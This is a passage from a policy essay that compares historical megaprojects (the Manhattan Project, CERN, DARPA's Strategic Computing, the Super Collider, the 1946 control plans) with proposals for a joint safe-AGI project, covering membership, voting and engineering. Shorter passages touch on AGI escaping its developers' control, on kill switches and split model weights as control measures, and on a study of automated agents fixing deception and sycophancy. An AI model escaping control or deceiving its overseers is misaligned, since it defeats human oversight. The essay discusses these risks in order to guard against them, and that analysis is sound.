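CERN began with a conversation between the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer and François de Rose, who represented France on the United Nations atomic energy commission in the late 1940s. In an interview that CERN has republished, de Rose recalled Oppenheimer telling him that European countries would have to pool their resources to afford the machines that physics would soon need. In 1949 de Rose and the physicist Francis Perrin took the idea around Europe's capitals but failed to interest anyone. Physicists feared that a big centre would take money from their own laboratories. Ministers associated atomic research with bombs and worried about upsetting the Americans.

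The founders avoided the second objection by choosing high-energy particle physics. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) explains that governments were willing to spend money on atomic energy, but it also made them secretive and reluctant to cooperate. Particle physics was close enough to atomic energy to benefit national programmes without involving their secrets. The campaign for European unity also helped, since its leaders were looking for things that countries could do together. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi publicly supported regional laboratories at a UNESCO conference in Florence, which eased the worry about American disapproval.

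Italy, France and Belgium then pledged about $10,000 between them. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, chose a group of physicists as personal advisers instead of asking governments to send representatives. The physicists agreed on a plan before any government had to respond. The plan included an accelerator "second to none in the world", but they first asked for only $200,000–250,000, to pay for 12 to 18 months of planning. Eleven governments signed an agreement in February 1952, and enough of them ratified it within three months. Kowarski thinks this was possible because the sum was so small.

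The planners' cost estimate for the first seven years rose from 120 million to 130 million Swiss francs, or about $30 million. Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, and ratification took until September 1954. Builders started excavating near Geneva four months before ratification was complete. The organisers were confident enough to go ahead, although the money would have been wasted if ratification had failed.

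Kowarski credits CERN's success to an exciting machine, the involvement of scientists at every stage and a cheap start. Advocates of an AGI project could imitate all three, but CERN's circumstances would be harder to reproduce. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) emphasises the movement for European integration and the state of nuclear physics after Hiroshima. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, adds that Rabi saw the laboratory as a peaceful compensation for the atomic bomb.

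Using CERN as a precedent for AGI also has a more basic problem. CERN's convention, quoted in its *Where did it all begin?*, forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. The founders won support by avoiding dangerous research, whereas a safe AGI project would have to do such research and could not publish its model weights.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

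The closest precedent in AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the US Defense Department started in 1983. Two years earlier Japan's trade ministry had announced a "Fifth Generation" programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. American computer scientists warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing, as it already had in consumer electronics.

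Robert Kahn, who ran computing research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to advance chips, computer design and AI together. His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would be more willing to fund things the armed forces could use. So in the plan they published in October 1983, they promised the army a self-driving vehicle, fighter pilots an electronic assistant, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA wanted about $600 million over five years. About a year after Kahn started promoting the idea, it received about $50 million for the first year.

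Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, worked in a few narrow fields. DARPA assumed, on thin technical evidence, that faster computers would let them do much more. Some computer scientists objected that such programs would be too unreliable for battle, but DARPA went ahead.

DARPA spent about $1 billion extra on computing research over ten years through its Strategic Computing Initiative. This paid for better hardware and some useful software, but the researchers never achieved the general machine intelligence they wanted. In the late 1980s new managers cut the AI work and turned towards high-performance computing. Japan's Fifth Generation programme ended in 1992, also far short of its aims.

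American officials also overestimated a rival in the late 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and rushed to build their own. In 1961 they learned that it had four. Advocates can win money quickly with claims about a rival, and the sponsor may find out only years later that the claims were wrong.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

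American physicists began to plan the Superconducting Super Collider in 1982. The ring would be about 87 kilometres around and give protons some twenty times the energy they reached in the most powerful accelerator of the 1980s. The next year physicists at CERN, which was founded partly to help Europe catch up with America, discovered the W and Z particles. The *New York Times* ran an editorial headed "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero", and CERN's success became an argument for American spending.

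The technical case was much stronger than DARPA's. Physicists had already built smaller machines of the same kind, and the government spent roughly $20 million a year on design for several years. President Reagan approved the collider in January 1987, telling his advisers to "throw deep", an American football term for a long and risky pass. The estimated cost was $4.4 billion.

Twenty-five states competed to host the collider. After Texas won in 1988, politicians from the other states had less reason to support it. The estimated cost passed $8 billion in 1991 and reached about $11 billion in 1993. Officials had presented the collider as proof of American leadership, and then had to ask other countries to help pay for it. They hoped for a large contribution from Japan, which never came. By then the Cold War was over, Congress wanted to reduce the deficit, and CERN was planning a collider that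 American physicists could use. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion.

A joint AGI project could face the same difficulty. An advocate might tell Congress that the project will keep America ahead, then ask Japan and Germany to help pay for it. But Japanese and German ministers would already have heard the first argument. The collider also shows that a president's approval guarantees little when a project needs new money from the legislature every year.

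### The plans of 1946

Physicists began to argue for international control of atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb. Ord recounts that in 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to avoid an arms race by telling the Soviet Union about the weapon before using it. He convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea outright.

The bombing of Hiroshima made such ideas respectable. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the US government, proposing an international authority that would control uranium supplies and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The plan resembles a joint AGI project whose members forbid frontier training elsewhere. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States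 would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN commission voted in December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from this episode that radical plans to control powerful technologies can attract broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises their reasons for the plan's failure as growing hostility between the powers, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. China could raise the same objection to MacAskill's joint project.

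The superpowers later agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this was possible only because by then each could destroy the other, so both gained from keeping the weapons away from everyone else. Fear of the technology persuaded them only once they were in equal danger, not while one had the bomb and the other was trying to get it.

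### What persuaded the sponsors

The sums in this table are in the money of the time.

| Case | Trigger | Rival | Technical evidence | First sum | Final sum | Years to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Discovery of fission, then war | Germany | MAUD report, confirmed by a US review | $6,000 | $1.83 billion | 3.4, from Einstein's letter to full approval |
| CERN | Cost of new accelerators; European unity | US laboratories | Working accelerators in the US | $10,000 | About $30 million planned over seven years | 3.6 from the first public proposal to signing, 4.8 to ratification |
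| Strategic Computing | Japan's 1981 announcement | Japan | Expert systems in narrow fields | About $50 million | About $1 billion | About 1 |
| Super Collider | Physicists' plans; CERN's discoveries | CERN | Smaller machines and a detailed design | About $20 million a year | About $2 billion, then cancelled | About 4.5 |
| Control plans of 1946 | Hiroshima | Soviet Union | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | None | None | Never approved |

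The quality of the technical evidence does not explain which projects got funded. DARPA won the fastest approval despite having the weakest evidence, and the collider's designers lost their project even though they had some of the best. The MAUD report mattered because it connected the evidence to something Roosevelt already needed, a weapon in time for the war.

Nobody in these cases won money by arguing that a technology was dangerous and that a careful developer should therefore build it first. Szilard came closest, because his fear of the bomb made him want the United States to have one. But officials responded to the danger of a German bomb, and they gave his views on restraint little weight once they had agreed to build an American one. Bush briefed Roosevelt in October 1941 and then told the scientists not to discuss policy at all. The campaigners of 1946 made the danger of the technology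 their main argument and got a serious hearing at the highest level, but no agreement.

This suggests that an advocate will need to offer a sponsor something besides safety. Rivalry has worked best, though it makes a pause difficult. CERN is a more encouraging example, because its members wanted prestige, better science and a symbol of unity, none of which required beating an enemy. Its peaceful purpose also attracted them. But CERN was cheap, and governments may not be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars for similar reasons.

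### Whether the comparisons mislead

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project as a precedent and compares people who expect AGI soon with Szilard, whose early warnings were poorly received. The comparison is flattering but weak evidence. Many people whose warnings were ignored turned out to be wrong, and although Szilard succeeded in raising the alarm, he did not gain control over what the government built.

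Many writers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and she lists the usual objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead the work, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The article in War on the Rocks adds that armies guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

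For someone trying to win approval, the role of companies is probably the most important difference. Roosevelt did not have to take over work on the atomic bomb from private companies. A president who started an AGI project today would have to hire, merge or restrict some of the most valuable companies in the country, and they could lobby against it. Ord adds that the world is not on the brink of total war. A crash programme looks much more expensive when there is no war budget to compare it with.

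Hatz still defends the comparison. She argues that a failed policy can serve as a warning even if the technologies differ, and that the proposals of 1946 make equally radical ideas about AI easier to discuss. Ord's history of Soviet spying is one useful warning. Important ideas leaked from the American and British programmes despite the security at Los Alamos, and he thinks an AI project's ideas would leak about two months to two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that developers cannot leave safety research until just before they reach AGI, because their rivals would be close behind. This is a problem for any plan to build a lead and then use it to pause, including MacAskill's. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual help from communist sympathisers, so leaks from an AI project might be slower.

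Responding to the 2024 commission's call for a race to AGI, Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model. They argue that a secret military project would make the public suspicious of AI, concentrate power and provoke China. They propose a public, civilian programme that would pay for AI education, uses in healthcare and government, new research approaches, safety and security work, shared data and more electricity, and would include diplomacy with China.

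They put the cost of both historical projects at about 0.4% of US GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. For the Manhattan Project, that was the peak annual cost. By Ord's figures, its total cost was about 0.75% of one year's GDP, or an average of 0.25% a year over its three main years.

Apollo is a better model for winning public support, because people could watch it and benefit from it, but it is a worse model for restraint. President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, and in 1962 he privately told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" for its own sake. Chessen and Martell also want AI to spread quickly through American society, and they reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon". If they are right, openness would do little harm. But if AGI could escape its developers' control or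 help someone build a bioweapon, the project would need much of the secrecy they dislike.

### Requests that governments refused

Four of these five cases won approval, which makes persuasion look easier than it is. Historians write much more about projects that governments built than about proposals that ministries rejected. Many people would never have heard of de Rose's failed 1949 tour if CERN had not succeeded afterwards.

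The atomic bomb allows a fairer test, because all five major powers of the Second World War considered building one. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment. German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, months before Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt. Both Germany and Britain committed moderate resources sooner than the United States did. Japan had about 100 researchers working on the bomb in the early 1940s. The Soviet Union made its programme a lower priority when Germany invaded, and in 1943 the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

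Only the United States paid for a full atomic bomb programme during the Second World War. Its scientists were not the first to persuade their government, and for two years they were among the least successful. But the country had the means to carry out the programme because it was rich, far from the fighting and home to many of the physicists who had fled Hitler. The British had the best report but could not pay for what it recommended. Middle powers that become convinced of the need for safe AGI may also be unable to pay for it.

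## Specifying the project: purpose, members and control

Governments paid for earlier projects when doing so served an aim they already had. An advocate of a safe AGI project therefore has to tell a minister what the project would build, who would control it and what the minister's country would get.

### Whether a better plan would help

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, recommended a "CERN for AI" in a guest lecture in late 2024. Asked why the idea was controversial, he said it could go against some parties' interests. He took this answer back in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He now thought the main obstacle was the idea's low "policy readiness", meaning that nobody had a detailed plan that dealt with the obvious doubts about feasibility and fitted the incentives of companies and countries.

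He said he changed his mind because he thought it bad form to explain away other people's opinions as bias, and because he expected some versions of the project to suit AI companies. He had also told the same audience that more detail would bring more support. But he conceded that other versions could make AI companies' share prices collapse, and that this probably affects what some people think of the idea.

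*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that political agreement has to come first because it lets the technical work happen inside the negotiations. Countries signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer before they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and tightened the detailed controls gradually with experts' advice.

Both views have some historical support. The detailed 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy failed because the superpowers did not trust each other, but CERN won approval after its founders chose a field of physics that suited governments' interests.

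Since Brundage's lecture, advocates have published a draft treaty, a 50-page European blueprint and several other plans, but no government has started to build any of them. This is weak evidence that interests are the bigger obstacle, because the plans are recent and still have gaps that a finance minister would notice. Brundage stopped after 10,000 words without explaining how anyone would make money from the project's technology. MacAskill gives eight countries a joint share of 15% but does not divide it among them.

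### One name for several projects

People can support a "CERN for AI" without noticing that its details are unspecified. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found many overlapping and competing descriptions of such an organisation and sorted them into five concepts. A minister who agrees to a "CERN for AI" could have any of the five in mind. The report suggests assessing each concept with Porter's five forces, a method businesses use to analyse competition in an industry.

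The proposals differ in purpose. Wright, in a project for a 2023 course on AI governance, found it unclear whether they were meant to promote safety or more capable AI. The European Commission has also used the CERN name, but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* complains that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed, and contrasts them with the binding treaty behind CERN. Belfield avoids the name because frontier AI has military uses.

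A proposal has to settle what the project builds, who belongs, who votes, who does the engineering, whether members ban frontier development elsewhere, and what non-members receive. Six designs answer many of these questions:

- MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", from his note for Forethought, is a treaty organisation in which member countries buy shares.
- Brundage's "CERN for AI" is a civilian collaboration that a few companies and countries would start, and that others would join until it led the field.
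- Belfield's public-private partnership would combine the US government's authority with allies' money and companies' expertise.
- Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, propose a European research institution. They wrote their plan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.
- Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have enough money, talent or industry to affect AI development. They would build frontier AI without American help.
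- Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more companies and let people and governments all over the world buy shares in them.

### What to build, and in what order

Brundage's plan has four steps, which may overlap:

1. Members develop chips and data centres that are secure enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing model weights.
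2. They work together on safety. Companies test each other's models for dangerous flaws, use AI to speed up safety research and agree on rules for training more capable systems. The public helps decide how much risk to accept, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the next level of capability.
3. Members pool their computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI far beyond human ability.
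4. They distribute the benefits around the world, mostly through remote access or weaker versions of the AI.

He puts security first because members who pooled their best methods without it would probably lose them to thieves, some of whom would be reckless. This order also makes the plan easier to argue for, since secure data centres would be useful even if the later steps never happened. But companies would keep improving their models during the first two steps, and one could reach AGI before the project had pooled anything. MacAskill's larger training runs are meant to prevent this by putting the project well ahead early on.

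Belfield proposes starting with a pilot in which the partners train one frontier model under strict security and testing. If it went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger model. No government would have to commit the whole sum at the start, which was also one of CERN's attractions.

The other three designs do not clearly put safety first. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for basic research on making AI reliable, because they expect money to shift towards quick results. But they also want the institution to strengthen Europe's economy and security, and they do not say which aim should take priority when these conflict. Leicht's coalition is meant to free its members from dependence on the United States. In Bostrom's model, profit would motivate many of a company's decisions, and governments would set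 the safety rules. An advocate who adopted any of these designs would have to add a mandate that ranks safety above the sponsor's other aims.

The designers also need to decide whether to allow military use. Brundage says this is one of the parts he is most unsure about. He prefers a civilian project but might allow defensive military work. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies shared the costs and the United States got the most advanced capabilities first.

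### Who belongs

The US-led designs draw on two groups of countries. The Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan are important to the supply of advanced chips.

| Design | First members | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Five Eyes, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | China and Taiwan may join later, but not as founders |
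| Brundage | US in the lead, with the other Five Eyes, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and some link to the EU | Eventually everyone, with early talks about China |
| Belfield | US, UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies | Agreements with rivals, but no joint project with China |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and its close economic partners, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Partial membership for some others |
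| Leicht | EU, Canada, Australia | UK, Japan and South Korea if they change their minds |
| Bostrom | No member states | Anyone may invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country |

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Belfield includes Taiwan because it makes the chips, and he thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. The choice depends on whether the advocate is more worried about a Chinese rival or about the chip supply.

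Getting the first members to commit is hard because nobody wants to give up an advantage alone. Brundage suggests an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Members could also take turns increasing their contributions. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%.

MacAskill wants the allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington so that they have more bargaining power. Leicht worries that the United States would break up such a coalition by making separate offers to its members. For example, it might offer the UK new data centres and an exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance.

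Leicht wrote in June 2026, just after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. The government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and he says officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Even so, he doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would join, because they need American security guarantees.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also describes a partnership without the United States or China. It gives a more optimistic assessment of computing power, suggesting that members could probably get enough by coordinating their existing and planned data centres. It says the partnership could bring members a market as well as independence, because hospitals, banks and other cautious customers may want AI from countries with strong data protection and courts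 they trust.

### Who decides

Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. It would consult allies and companies, which could object or leave but would have no formal vote. He thinks the need to keep them in the project would still restrain the government, and that a dangerous training run would be hard to start secretly because so many partners would have to know about it.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a governing board with one representative from each country. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. One board of independent experts would check that the institution kept to its mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing models. Neither could overrule the countries. An executive director would run the institution from day to day, leaving only the largest questions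 to politicians.

Brundage would require wider approval for riskier decisions, and he might leave some of them to randomly chosen people, but he does not give a voting formula. He worries that a country with a secret AI project of its own could use its vote to delay the shared one.

Bostrom separates profits from votes. In his example, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000, but all three earn profits. He would let anyone buy Class A shares and might keep the others for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules. The numbers are only illustrations, but control would depend heavily on how many votes each class has. If founders held 1% of all shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

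### What the United States could do with 52%

MacAskill's plan is specific enough to test. Bostrom recounts that countries in the original Intelsat had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and that the United States dominated it at first but gradually lost power. In MacAskill's version, the shares are:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", which have stopped frontier training outside the project and have not attacked its members;
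- 23% for sale to other countries, companies and individuals.

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Everyone else together has 48% of the votes, so they cannot make any decision that the United States opposes.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States is about 14.7 percentage points short. The nine founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. The average founding ally has just under 2%, so if one voted no, the United States would have to find votes outside the founding group.

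| Decision | Votes needed | Can the US decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Start or delay a training run, within the agreed safety policy | Half | Yes |
| Let a member train a very large model of its own | Half | Yes |
| Choose the company that builds AGI | Two-thirds | No |
| Limit the values and loyalties that developers give the AI | Two-thirds | No |
| Deploy a model or release its weights | Two-thirds | No |
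| Agree on the safety policy or amend the treaty | Two-thirds | No |

The first two rows follow from their absence from MacAskill's list of major decisions. As a result, the United States could refuse to pause even if every other member wanted to, unless the safety policy already required a pause.

The allies' power to block a major decision depends on which version of the plan a government adopts. MacAskill's main proposal also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need the support of five allies, so any four allies could block a decision. The four chip-supply countries could do this together.

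His draft treaty mentions only the share of votes. Under that rule, the allies would need more than a third of all votes to block a decision. Their 15% would leave them at least 18.4 points short. Even with the votes of every country in good standing, they would have only 25%, so they would also need support from countries that had bought some of the remaining shares.

Because companies and individuals can buy shares but cannot vote, the United States could hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. MacAskill says that the United States gets 52% of the votes, so he may intend to fix its voting share at that level, but the draft treaty doesn't do so. An allied negotiator should insist on either a fixed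 voting share or the rule about six founders.

The allies would also have some physical control. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders consented. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project after it had built AGI.

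A kill switch that any founder could use alone would let a single country, such as New Zealand, stop the whole project. Bostrom describes a way to avoid this, in which each country regularly sends the data centres a coded message and the centres keep running as long as they receive enough messages. If eight allies held keys and the data centres needed three messages, at least six allies would have to withhold theirs to stop the work.

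### Who does the engineering

MacAskill and Belfield would both rely on existing companies. Belfield wants a lead contractor, with subcontractors from the participating countries. The government would provide land, permits, energy and security, and would order the next generation of chips in advance. He thinks the United States is very unlikely to nationalise the companies, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to long legal fights.

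Brundage wants companies to share much more with each other. This might require an exemption from competition law. It would also increase the damage that one spy or disloyal employee could do, so he would experiment with dividing secret methods among separate groups. Dividing them too finely could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

Europe and the middle powers have a harder problem because they have no leading AI company to hire. Persuading one to move there would not solve it. Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a frontier developer depends mainly on huge data centres and access to capital, which it could not bring with it.

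Petropoulos and colleagues propose an institution that would employ some researchers directly and fund others at universities and companies. They recommend setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU uses for research partnerships with industry. A Joint Undertaking can accept private money, admit countries outside the EU and pay higher salaries than most public bodies. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, took this form and was operating ten months after the proposal. But by 2023 it had only 36 staff and was struggling to recruit specialists.

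### Whether others may develop frontier AI

In MacAskill's treaty, members need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. They must also let inspectors check that the model won't be able to do much AI research by itself. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improve. It is a thousand times higher than the one in the prohibition that Scher and colleagues propose.

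Belfield would bring in outside developers only after the partnership had proved itself. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on training, but it would require Nvidia and its suppliers to turn away some of their largest customers.

Brundage doesn't require a ban at the start. He expects the project to attract enough talent and computing power to stay ahead, while members use their intelligence services to watch for rivals. The plans for Europe and the middle powers don't restrict American or Chinese companies, so either project would add another developer to the race.

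Bostrom's model works with one company or several. If a government wanted only one, it could encourage mergers or refuse to license the others. He points out that no form of organisation creates a monopoly by itself. For example, the Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat. The main benefit MacAskill expects from a joint project therefore depends more on the ban than on the shares and votes.

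### What outsiders receive

MacAskill proposes reserving 10% of the project's profits for non-member countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided according to population. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and the right to trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with members.

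Brundage would distribute the benefits more widely because everyone bears the risk. People everywhere could use weaker versions of the AI, and some could use the strongest version for local problems. He leaves open whether it would ever be safe to publish the weights.

Belfield concentrates on participating countries, where citizens might use the AI over the internet or licensed organisations might run copies of it. He suggests giving rivals edited versions of risk assessments and test results, which could reassure them without revealing technical secrets. In a related proposal, he would stop countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

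In the European plan, universities and businesses from non-member countries could take part in some research under strict security rules. Bostrom would let outsiders buy shares, which favours the rich. He replies that a national American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is one person owning everything, he puts world share ownership at about 0.90–0.92 and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. This comparison assumes that AI shares would be distributed like other shares, and it would not hold for votes if a few investors had most of the Class C shares.

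### What each design offers, and who would refuse it

Some of the refusals in this table are predictions by the designers, and others follow from what the sponsor would have to give up.

| Design | What it offers sponsors | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | The US gets a majority, chips and help with the cost. Allies get profits and some power to block decisions. | A US government that expects to win alone |
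| Brundage | Countries get better security and less need for an arms race. Companies get protection from nationalisation. | A leading company unwilling to share its secrets, or a defence ministry that wants weapons |
| Belfield | The US keeps control and shares the cost. Allies get access and are consulted. | An ally that insists on a vote |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Europe gets AI it can trust, new industry and less dependence on foreign suppliers. | A government that wants results at the frontier immediately, or one that will pay only for a global monopoly |
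| Leicht | Members get AI that Washington cannot cut off. | The UK, Japan and South Korea |
| Bostrom | Governments need not pay. Investors get profits, and the host country gets most of the tax. | A government that wants direct control, or a rival that fears the US will restrict sales |

MacAskill and Belfield propose similar incentives for the United States. Allies can offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. Belfield doubts that Japan and South Korea would carry out such a threat, because they rely on the United States for defence against China. MacAskill argues that the threat need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under his plan.

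That answer is less convincing if Washington objects even to the little that is asked of it. A president who believes AGI will be decisive might refuse to let four allies block its deployment. The allies might have equally good reasons to reject Belfield's partnership, in which they would help pay for a system that another country controlled. More detail can help the two sides compromise, but the United States cannot make a decision alone if allies can block it. On this point, Brundage's original answer about interests seems better than his correction.

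European governments would have more control over the project planned by Petropoulos and colleagues, and might also profit from it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes paying members dividends from commercial models. Petropoulos and colleagues want seven-year funding commitments like those CERN's members make. These commitments may be harder to secure than the initial money.

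Leicht presents his coalition as either a plan or a demonstration that it could never work. According to Reed's summary of an interview with him, he would rather see middle powers supply parts, factories and data centres to the American AI industry in return for access. guywj's response in *The Future's Not Set* praises his essay but warns that setting the bar so high could become an argument for doing nothing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a cheaper alternative, in which these countries concentrate on robots and industrial AI and use joint government purchasing to create a market for their own companies. A minister who mainly wants independence may prefer this approach, which would not require anyone to build AGI.

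Bostrom's model probably faces the fewest obstacles at home, because it is, as he describes it, basically the status quo. He says he doesn't hold the proposal with very high conviction. Foreign governments may find it less attractive, because most of the tax would go to the host country. Bostrom also thinks China might be more willing to close its own AGI projects for an organisation like Intelsat than for an American company, even one in which China could buy shares.

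## Showing that the project is technically possible and what it costs

A minister who likes one of these designs still has to get the money from a finance ministry, where officials will ask what it would buy. Roosevelt paid for a bomb that physicists had told him they could build. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so an advocate of a safe AGI project cannot honestly promise an aligned one. The advocate can offer research towards a method and the authority to delay building a superintelligence until somebody finds it. Whether that is worth billions depends on how much faster the research would go with more money.

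### When money speeds up research

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell that AGI was close enough for a crash programme to reach it. They consider a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the last, so hiring more people helps little. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later the problem had become a list of engineering tasks, such as separating isotopes.

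Levin and Maas call the period after such a list exists a "runway". A state on the runway could cut a decade or more of work to a few years by spending about 0.4% of its GDP a year, which for the United States in 2020 was $80 billion. They suggest six signs that a field has got there:

- Researchers have divided the problem into parts that would together solve it.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of computing power, data or time will bring.
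- Progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy, than on rare talent.
- There are several promising approaches to try at once.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments act as if the goal were in reach, for example by suddenly seeking far more money.

In 2020 they thought AGI research had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. Funding now suggests the opposite. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing. AI may also be starting to speed up its own development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates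 frontier models, concludes that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for this.

But the six signs don't measure progress on making AGI safe. If AGI research is on the runway and alignment still needs theoretical breakthroughs, a large budget will speed up the dangerous work of building AGI before it speeds up alignment. Levin and Maas add that a government that believes it is on the runway has a reason to race, because it will think its rivals can sprint to AGI too.

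### What researchers would have to understand first

*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a forum post from about 2022, applies similar reasoning to an alignment project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. The project would start when the scientists and relevant decision-makers realise that AGI is months or a few years away. The writer thinks even very large sums would fail without a common understanding of the danger. The writer also doubts that 40 highly motivated and well-funded scientists could solve the problem in a few years without a rough plan for building an aligned system.

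The post therefore recommends research that makes the danger clearer, so that top scientists will want to join. It also recommends research that narrows the possible approaches to one that a large team could scale up. More than a thousand AI company employees have since asked for help pacing progress, so scientists may be closer to agreeing on the danger than on a plan.

Readers of the post compared this with what physicists knew in 1942. One reduced the bomb to two unknowns, the amount of uranium-235 it needed and the rate at which a plant could separate it. Dividing the first by the second gave the time required. Early estimates of the amount differed by a factor of ten, so the work could have taken anywhere from one year to ten, but physicists knew which experiments would settle the question. They trusted the theory enough to use the uranium bomb without testing it first. Developers might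 be unable to test a superintelligence safely, and they have no comparable theory or pair of numbers to measure.

Another reader suggested developing tools to read an AI's internal beliefs, then using them to find out whether an early AGI expected a catastrophe if it got access to the internet. If it did, that would be better evidence than abstract argument, and might persuade governments to impose strict controls, which could give alignment researchers 30 years instead of five. But tools that could reliably read an AGI's beliefs would already solve a good part of the alignment problem.

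### Evidence that money can buy progress

Some alignment research seems ready for a large budget. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents as alignment researchers on ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had one graphics chip and about half an hour of training. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours. They could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or see the test questions, and the experimenters rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

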